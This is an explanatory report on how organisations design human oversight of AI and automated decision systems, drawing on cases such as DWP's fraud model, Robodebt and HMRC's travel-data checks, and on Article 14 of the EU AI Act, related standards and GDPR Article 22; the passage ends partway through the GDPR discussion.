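# Designing human oversight of AI systems

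## What human oversight is, and how it comes to exist only on paper

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system in use and intervening to reduce its risks. The people who do this work include radiologists who check scans that software has marked as normal, operators who watch warehouse robots from a control room, and benefits officials who confirm or reject fraud flags. Organisations rely on them to catch errors that testing did not remove, and several laws, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, require oversight for certain uses. But often nobody has checked whether the person assigned can actually catch a mistake.

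### The official who confirms the flag

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, and offers new claimants an advance while they wait for their first payment. In 2024-25 it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model scores the requests for fraud risk, and high-scoring ones go to an employee who looks at the evidence and approves or declines. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, the department calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard". The official line in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* is shorter: "Real people always make the final call". (The decision concerns a payment. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer, the department stated that it does not use AI to refer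 claims directly for fraud investigation.)

The employee reviewing a case sees no risk score and does not know whether the model selected it. DWP also mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests, so that reviewers cannot assume every case is suspect. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk, based on the reviewers' decisions. Since reviewers do not know which cases the model selected, the difference must come from the cases themselves, not from deference to the model.

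It is harder to tell whether they are right, because DWP counts a flag as correct when the reviewer declines the payment. Suppose the model flags 100 requests, of which 40 are fraudulent. If the reviewer judges every request correctly, DWP will count 40 flags as correct. But if the reviewer declines all 100, the model will look perfect even though 60 honest people were refused an advance. Some wrong refusals may come to light when claimants appeal or apply again, but this measure cannot reveal them. Agreement between the model and the reviewer is also weak evidence that either is right, because the model learned from the outcomes of past requests and may have learned earlier reviewers' habitual mistakes.

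Reviewers also do not see every request, because DWP approves some automatically. A fraudulent request that the model scores as safe reaches a reviewer only if the random sample or some other control selects it.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud and set penalties. The program decided more than 20,000 cases alone, and staff had some involvement in about 28,000 others, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The computer-only cases had a 93% error rate. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed roughly half of the cases with staff involvement, and even among those it had reversed about 44%, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. Staff may have prevented some errors, though the two sets of cases may also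 have differed from the start.

Organisations can also drop a check that works. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, compares Child Benefit claims with airline travel data to find parents who have left the country. This data matching need not involve AI, but staff are in the same position as people overseeing an AI system, because they review cases that a computer has flagged. In a 2024 pilot, they checked payroll records early on to see whether the parent was still earning wages in the UK. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use. It judged the payroll check too complicated for temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, as Dunton (2026) recounts in *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC then suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. The share of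 investigated matches that it confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38%, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). People were involved throughout, but during the rollout no one with the right skill compared the computer's matches with an independent record before payments stopped. HMRC restored the early check in March 2026.

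### A definition that begins with assignment

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science seminar centre, to work out what the term "human oversight" should cover. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues reported on the meeting in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) developed the results into a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should.

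In this definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has designated particular people, trained them for the role and given them a place in its structure. An employee who happens to see the output while doing something else does not qualify. The definition also treats oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe. An organisation cannot measure this by counting reviews and overrides (cases where a reviewer replaces the system's output with their own decision).

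Gaube and colleagues distinguish three meanings of effective oversight, some more ambitious than others. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy also requires the person to leave good outputs alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. A hospital that has arranged only for handover should not promise synergy.

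The definition also allows for several people doing different jobs. For example, a radiologist might correct individual reports in real time, while a designer watches for a decline in accuracy over many scans and retrains the system, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. This division matters because some failures do not show up in single cases. Someone who reads job applications one at a time will have trouble noticing that a ranking tool disadvantages older applicants across thousands of cases. However, when Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

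Harm reduction is the right measure of oversight, but it is hard to apply because it requires some idea of what would have happened without the reviewer. Measurement also can't determine how much mitigation is "sufficient". The lawyers at the Langer and colleagues seminar concluded that any such threshold needs a normative judgment, so someone has to make and defend it.

### In the loop, on the loop

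With a "human in the loop", an output takes effect only after a person acts on it. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A computer that needs approval won't carry out its suggestion without a response, while one that allows a short time for a veto will go ahead, even though the two screens may look almost the same.

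One person can hold both positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. For emergency braking the driver is neither, because the car brakes faster than anyone could react, and a person can only adjust the settings beforehand. Periodic review of logs can improve future decisions but comes too late for those already in force.

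Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person to approve each output can protect less than having a person monitor the system with the power to stop it. An approval step guarantees only that a person does something before each output, even if it is just a click. It doesn't ensure that the person meets Baum and Laux's conditions for oversight, which are to be systematically prepared for the job and in a position to monitor and intervene so as to substantially reduce risk. An official who approves everything without reading it therefore provides no oversight, while a colleague who doesn't approve individual outputs may provide a good deal if they have good information and a working stop control. They add that a person whose approval keeps the process moving is part of that process and may lose the distance needed to judge it.

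This argument is about what is possible, and it compares a bad gate with a good switch. A gate has one clear advantage, since an absent or sleeping reviewer holds up the decision, while an absent or sleeping monitor lets it go ahead. Baum and Laux themselves grant that monitoring can be harder, because it demands sustained attention without the engagement of taking part. They also reserve the word "oversight" for the on-the-loop role. Gaube and colleagues use the word more loosely, so a radiologist can be both the user of a diagnostic tool and its overseer. The looser usage seems more practical, because many organisations give the oversight job to the same official who signs off the decision.

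### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system must meet four conditions to be effective.

The reviewer needs to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Sterz and colleagues call this epistemic access. The knowledge need not be perfect, but it may have to include social or cultural matters that never appear on the screen.

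Oversight also requires causal power, the power to change the outcome. What counts depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applicants it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control. Examples are a stop button that does not work and the option to object in an office that ignores objections by default.

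Fitness to act (their term is self-control) means that the reviewer can decide what to do and then do it. A reviewer who is severely short of sleep may be unable to. A healthy reviewer may also be unable to if the job is so uneventful that their mind wanders, but in that case the fault is in the job.

Finally, the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. Sterz and colleagues call this having "fitting intentions". One of their examples is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A more ordinary example is a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also keep the shortlist fair. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people whose applications look weaker.

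Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing to meet another. A clearer explanation of the output does not help if nobody carries out the reviewer's overrides. A single change in how reviewers work can also undermine several conditions at once. A reviewer with only a few seconds per case cannot take in the facts, and one with even less time may be unable to intervene. Requiring reviewers to justify each override may make them more careful, or it may discourage them from overriding.

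DWP's reviewers clearly have the power to approve or decline, and the department states that they see all available and relevant information. Their fitness for the task is harder to judge from outside. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's transparency record for the same system, lists required training as "N/A", which may mean only that staff need no training in a model they do not know about. DWP also withholds the scale of use, so outsiders cannot work out the reviewers' caseloads.

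Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge and power is "sufficient", because a factory and a court need different amounts. Their conditions are best used as a guide to where an arrangement might fail. To find out whether a reviewer knows enough to catch a particular kind of error, an organisation can test the reviewer on cases where it already knows the answer.

### Twelve assumptions and the questions they replace

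In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve flawed assumptions that let organisations skip this work. The list is divided into three groups and covers simple rule-based systems as well as AI.

People make two assumptions about the technology. They expect a system to meet only the conditions its designers had in mind, and they expect it to pass unusual cases to a human. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died. The car did not detect that it was in a situation it could not handle, so it did not hand over control. A benefits system can also fail without warning when someone's income records contradict each other. People who design oversight on these assumptions do not ask how a reviewer will learn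 that a case is outside what the system can do, given that the system may not detect this itself.

The largest group, seven assumptions, concerns the way people and systems work together:

- automation does not influence human judgment;
- a decision is not automated if a human supervises it;
- the reviewer has the authority to decide;
- a human and a machine together do better;
- the reviewer has a workable way to override;
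- explanations improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a poor system.

In Poland's job centres, several of these failed together. From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In England in 2020, the exam regulator's algorithm gave around 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. In neither case had anyone asked what a person could change, or whether the result would have been any different without that person. Where staff lean heavily on a system's recommendations, the Supervisor advises presuming that the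 decision is automated and building the safeguards accordingly. That seems sound, because automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, can turn a recommendation into a decision without anyone having chosen that.

The remaining three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have suitable intentions. The safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was reportedly watching a television show. US investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to keep the driver attentive. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax data against welfare claims, many employees processed debt notices without proper review while their targets rewarded volume. The Supervisor attributes Robodebt to unsuitable intentions, but management set the targets, and employees with better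 intentions would have faced the same ones. A designer therefore has to consider not only whom to hire but also what the job trains people to do, how hours of the work affect them, and what it rewards.

The Supervisor picked these cases because they went wrong, so they illustrate the assumptions but cannot show how common each one is. The European Union paper's summary of the four conditions also replaces self-control with "agency", meaning the ability to override, which nearly repeats the condition of causal power. An organisation that worked from that summary alone could overlook the problem of tired and bored reviewers, even though the paper describes the Uber case a few pages earlier.

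### Human presence as reassurance

The failures described so far could all happen without any intent to mislead, but Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that developers, suppliers and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does, much as greenwashing makes a product sound good for the environment. They also argue that the loop is a poor metaphor for decision systems and obscures what the person in them does. The metaphor comes from engineering systems in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back, so there is an actual loop with a place for a person in it. A system that decides who gets a loan usually has no such return path. The phrase also has a friendlier everyday sense, in which a colleague kept "in the loop" receives information and normally need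 not act on it.

They also point to a legal motive. Some data protection rights in the EU apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Rules like these benefit an organisation that names a human, largely regardless of what that human achieves.

When someone claims that a system has human oversight, Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human is helping to train the system or taking part in live decisions. If the decisions are live, they ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. Where the human has no evident effect, they would call the claim humanwashing. That conclusion is a little quick, because a reviewer may do good that nobody has measured, and an organisation may sincerely believe in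 its reviewers. Wilson and colleagues also do not count how often the practice occurs. But they seem right to place the burden of proof on the organisation making the claim, because it is usually the only one with the records to test it.

### Assumed and designed oversight

Assumed oversight gets credit for reducing risk because a person is present, without evidence that the person can detect and correct errors. In designed oversight, someone specified the task, people, powers, time, information and tests before the system went into use. Real arrangements often mix the two. For example, DWP clearly designed what its reviewers see, but it assumes they are accurate when it measures whether a flag was correct.

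| | Assumed oversight | Designed oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Review the output" | Specific errors to look for, and criteria for stepping in |
| Authority | A right to override that exists in the written procedure | Overrides that take effect, and managers who accept them |
| Time | Whatever the caseload leaves | Enough time per case, with the staff to provide it |
| Information | The output, perhaps with a score | Evidence that lets the reviewer check the output independently |
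| Proof | A person signed off | Reviewers' results on cases with known answers, and evidence of less harm |

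## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of these design choices in "high-risk" AI systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

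The Act divides the work between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. If a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a city council uses the ranking to decide whom to interview, the company is the provider and the council is the deployer. The council's recruiters, who check the ranking, are the reviewers, and Article 14 places no duty on them personally.

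### The article, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. This duty concerns the product itself and applies before any customer buys it, so the provider cannot meet it just by telling customers to keep a human in the loop. For example, if a hiring tool shows only names and scores, recruiters have nothing to check the ranking against, and taking more care will help them little.

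Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to consider both proper use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, a recruiter with too little time may well invite the top ten candidates without opening any applications. If the company sells the tool as an aid to reading applications, it arguably has to plan for this behaviour.

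The same paragraph gives special weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore meant as an additional protection. A company that knows its tool marks down people with career breaks must first try to fix the tool, and should rely on recruiters only for what it cannot fix.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the company could program the tool to hold each rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. It could also instruct the council to have a second recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked applications. The provider must identify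 both kinds of measure before the system goes on the market or into service.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Part of 14(4) | What the reviewer must be able to do | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Know that the tool misreads scanned documents, and notice when scores suddenly drop |
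| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high score can make a thin application look strong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "82" is a probability or a degree of match with the job description |
| (d) | Decide against using the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite a candidate whom the tool ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or bring it to a safe stop | Halt the ranking without rejecting everyone still waiting for a score |

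*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, describes Article 14 as a functional and relatively non-prescriptive standard, and finds this list to be its more prescriptive part. The list states what people must be able to do and leaves most of the engineering to the provider. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, it covers knowledge and power fairly well, but has almost nothing on fatigue, boredom or motives. Point (b) is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns awareness, and a recruiter can know all about automation bias and still go along with the ranking.

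Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires a person to approve each output, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have each verified and confirmed it. According to recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, both may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

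The second person helps more when the two reviewers work separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. Both will confirm only one false match in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if the second follows the first.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself for convenience. Still, a second check would seem most valuable in these fields, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

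The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page marks no change to this article.

### From the provider's risk analysis to the recruiter's desk

Several other articles help determine whether the reviewer actually has the abilities listed in paragraph 4. According to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, providers have design and information duties and deployers have operational duties. The hiring tool shows how the work passes from provider to deployer.

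Oversight begins with Article 9, which requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, design them out as far as is technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers the information they need, with training where appropriate. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool finds in tests that the tool scores people returning from parental leave below comparable applicants. Retraining the model reduces the difference but does not eliminate it. The provider then adds an oversight measure in which the tool marks every application with a gap in employment and a recruiter reads it in full.

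Article 13 requires the company to put this into the instructions for use, which must also describe the tool's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, how to interpret its output and which oversight measures go with it. All later oversight depends on these instructions. If the company leaves out the problem with parental leave, the recruiters will not know why some applications are marked, and they may start ignoring the marks.

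Under Article 26, the council must use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So the recruiters need to know the job they are filling and what the mark means, and their manager has to accept their decision to invite someone from the bottom of the list. The council can still organise its own staff as it chooses.

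Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions how much time human oversight should take. If the council receives 3,000 applications and each takes five minutes to read properly, recruiters need 250 hours to read them all. The council could sensibly interpret "necessary support" as including enough staff for this, but the Act gives no figure or method for calculating one.

The council must also monitor the tool in use. After some months, a recruiter might notice that applicants with foreign degrees never reach the top fifty. If the council has reason to think the tool threatens people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the Act) and suspend use. It therefore needs someone to watch for such patterns, as in the division of work that Gaube and colleagues describe.

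Article 27 also requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The council therefore has to do one, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool to hire cashiers normally does not. Among other things, the council must describe how it will implement the oversight measures set out in the instructions and what it will do if the risks materialise.

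On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Once it is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the authority of the results. The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. These trials might show whether the questions lead deployers to change their oversight arrangements or only to document them.

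The council could also end up with the company's duties. If its staff use a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs, the council may become the provider of a high-risk system, as the legal blog Data Protection Report points out. It would then have to meet Article 14 for a tool it did not design and may be unable to change. The same can happen if it puts its name on a company's high-risk system.

### A human decision does not lower the risk class

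All of these duties depend on the tool being high-risk, so providers have a reason to argue that theirs is not. Article 6(3) of the Act gives them an opening. It exempts some systems with an Annex III purpose if they do not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
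- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...", as quoted by Data Protection Report. The Commission's reason is that a human reviewer does not change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. A tool for ranking job applicants, for example, has the same purpose even if a recruiter checks the list and makes the decision.

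How people use a tool's output may still help the provider show that the tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission's examples of exempt systems include software that extracts information from CVs and software that schedules interviews. Tools that match and rank candidates are high-risk. A system that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description may be exempt, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself is not. A system that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption.

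According to Angene (2026) in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, an employer's tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final one. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that the draft also covers freelancers and platform workers.

The Commission's position seems right. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that high-risk systems must have human involvement to comply with the Act. If a provider could take a system out of the high-risk class by promising a human reviewer, it would also avoid Article 14, which requires that review to be effective.

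The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 June 2026 but had not published a final version by early December. It has no formal timetable for adopting one, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

Providers are also waiting for guidance on what Article 14 requires in practice. The May draft, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), covers only which systems are high-risk. In it, the Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements themselves and on the duties of providers and deployers, but there was no sign of these by early December either.

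### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a reviewer must be able to react. Technical standards are supposed to supply this kind of detail, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them for high-risk AI at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes the reference of such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it gains a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still find that it does not. A provider may comply by other means, but it must then show for itself that its system meets the requirements.

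The part on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the draft sets out terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN, Germany's standards body, released an English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

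DIN sells the draft but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings show which topics the standard covers, but not how strict its requirements are.

The text of Article 14 does not mention several of those topics. The clauses on risk management cover risk scenarios and then a "reaction timeframe", which might be a second or two for a warehouse robot and several days for a ranking of job applicants. Another clause applies when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which would seem to include the emergency braking in Baum and Laux's example. One clause is about overload and conflict, and another is about reviewing who has been assigned to oversight. If the overload clause applies to reviewers with too many cases, it would address the question of time, which the Act does not mention.

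The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories:

- In retrospective review, people examine what the system has already done. The council could check each month whom the tool had ranked low.
- In alert-triggered intervention, a warning calls the reviewer in, for example when an application looks unlike those on which the company tested the tool.
- In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system as it works.

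None of these headings includes a routine approval step before every output. The closest is a clause on remote biometric identification, which covers technical means of blocking unreviewed identifications. This fits Baum and Laux's view that oversight under Article 14 is essentially an on-the-loop role.

The draft treats automation bias under two headings, "awareness" and "testing". The second goes further than Article 14(4)(b), which mentions only awareness. A testing clause could require an experiment with real reviewers or only a written plan.

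The clauses on intervention deal separately with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which Article 14(4)(d) lists together. They also cover bringing the system to a safe state. A hiring tool that lets recruiters change a score but not withdraw a rejection already sent would support overriding but not reversing.

Further clauses set conditions, including "limitations on residual risk", for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. This suggests a limit on how much risk a provider may pass to its customers' staff. For biometric identification, the headings also cover reviewers' competence and their independence from one another, which the value of a second reviewer depends on.

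The draft does not yet give a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the usual formal vote if the public enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next edition. If this happens with prEN 18229-3, a weakness that critics found this autumn may remain in the first edition.

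Older advice, including VDE's article of February 2026, refers readers to Part 1 for human oversight, but CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page now lists logging as the subject of that part.

A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight. It was open for comment until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). An international standard gives a presumption of conformity under the Act only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the EU cites it in the Official Journal.

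### Spain's interim advice

Until the standard is ready, one of the more detailed official texts on Article 14 is a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. The guide is based on a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with help from potential regulators and outside experts. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the standards develop (AESIA, 2025).

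The guide goes through Article 14 in order and applies it to two invented systems, one that proposes welfare payments to families and another that proposes insulin doses. For each measure, it lists what the provider and the deployer each do. The provider of the welfare system, for instance, builds a screen that shows officials, in ordinary language, how accurate its predictions have been and whether similar families receive similar amounts. Technicians get the same information in technical terms. The deployer runs acceptance tests before use, brings managers, lawyers, technicians and auditors into one oversight structure, and trains staff and evaluates what they have learned. AESIA also suggests a test mode that produces deliberate errors to see whether reviewers notice them.

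The documentation list may be the most useful part for an organisation starting from nothing. It has 32 items, most of them assigned to the provider or the deployer. For example, the provider writes the manual for stopping the system, and the deployer explains whether people work in or on the loop. AESIA also wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. From these records, an organisation can at least see how often its reviewers disagree with the system.

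AESIA's weakest advice is about where to put the person. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when the number of actions is large, and advises against a human on the loop. It defines the on-the-loop role as stepping in after the fact, which leaves out someone who watches a live system and can stop it. The preference makes sense for an insulin dose, which nobody can take back once the patient has injected it. But a large volume of approvals also leads people to click "approve" without checking. Article 14 does not express this preference, and the draft European standard recognises both continuous monitoring and retrospective review. A provider that follows AESIA here may end up with oversight that is more burdensome but no more effective.

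The guide also tells reviewers that final responsibility for a prediction or decision rests with the people who interact with the system. This is understandable as a way of keeping staff alert, but it is misleading about the Act, which places the oversight duties on the provider and the deployer. A recruiter working with a poor interface and an unmanageable caseload is therefore not in breach of Article 14.

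### Dates and fines

Article 14 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this, in part because the standards were late. The rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* also notes.

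Systems on the market before a cut-off date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but they predate the amendment's adoption, so a provider relying on the exemption should check the current text. If the council buys its hiring tool early enough, its recruiters could work for years with a tool that nobody had to design for oversight.

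Article 99, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that fail to meet their obligations, including those under Article 14. The same ceiling applies to deployers that breach Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The ceiling does not cover failure to carry out an impact assessment, so the penalty for that depends on national rules.

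Each member state also decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined. In some countries, a council that assigned oversight to untrained staff might therefore pay nothing, while the software company could face a heavy fine for a tool that people cannot oversee. Regulators can also order corrections or take a system off the market, which may worry a provider with a single product more than a fine would.

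### Whether "enabled" is enough

Paragraph 4 of Article 14 requires the provider to ensure that reviewers are "enabled" to do five things. A serious objection to this as a safeguard is that reviewers can have all five abilities and still approve every bad ranking. On this reading, the provider complies once it has supplied a manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button.

The rest of the article makes that reading hard to defend. The list in paragraph 4 is meant to implement the first three paragraphs, and paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Suppose the company tests its tool with twenty trained recruiters who have plenty of time, and they miss nine out of ten strong candidates whom the tool wrongly ranked low. Even if every recruiter had an override button and knew about automation bias, it would be strange to say that people can oversee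 this tool effectively.

Baum and Laux read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring more than Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which calls for a person in the decision process. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that if reacting to faults as they occur is not effective enough, the provider must also make other forms of oversight possible.

Article 9 supports this reading. It requires the provider to test a high-risk system before sale, using metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, to ensure that the system meets all the requirements in that section of the Act, including Article 14. Together, the two articles imply that a provider needs some evidence that suitable reviewers can catch the errors that matter. But neither article sets a minimum hit rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers identify as wrong) or explicitly requires people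 to take part in the tests. A provider could therefore record a pass after checking only that the override button works.

The objection has more force against the deployer. Paragraph 1 is about what people can do with the system, so if the council gives the tool to a temporary worker with 400 applications a day, the resulting mistakes do not prove that the design was bad. The question then falls under Article 26, where *Regulating AI Agents* finds only one explicit duty about oversight, which is to ensure that the people doing it are competent, trained and properly authorised. The council has to monitor the tool, but no provision clearly requires it to measure whether its own recruiters catch errors. It also has to describe its oversight measures in its impact assessment, but it could do so accurately even if the measures did not work.

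Enforcement may not close this gap. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance before sale, with no outside body involved. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that Article 14 sets a capability standard that regulators can't verify any better than clients can. That seems too pessimistic, because an authority could give recruiters a set of applications with known errors and count how many they find, just as inspectors check a car's stopping distance by driving it and braking.

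The result of an oversight test depends on who takes it, how tired they are and how many cases they have, so a good score at the company's offices may not hold at the council. For such reasons, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets oversight apart from matters like documentation and cybersecurity, which auditors can check against fixed standards.

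The stronger reading of Article 14 is that a provider needs evidence that oversight can succeed, but a deployer has no clear duty to prove that it does. No court has confirmed this reading, because the article does not apply until December 2027. In the meantime, a council buying a recruitment system can use the purchase contract to fill this gap, by requiring the provider to share results from tests with real recruiters. The council can then repeat the tests with its own recruiters.

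## How other laws test whether a person really decides

Under the AI Act, a tool stays high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Under several data protection laws, by contrast, a decision with enough human involvement does not count as automated, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply to it.

Suppose two lenders use the same scoring model. The first lets the model refuse loans by itself, so the lender has to tell applicants this and let them contest the result. The second has a clerk confirm each refusal and concludes that it doesn't have to do either. That is reasonable if the clerk properly assesses every application, because the applicants have already had a human decision. But if the clerk just clicks "confirm", the second lender's applicants are worse off than the first's, because nobody tells them that a model decided and so they are unlikely to complain about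 it.

A law built this way gives organisations a reason to claim human involvement, so a lot depends on how it defines the term.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody objects.

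The article makes three exceptions, for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

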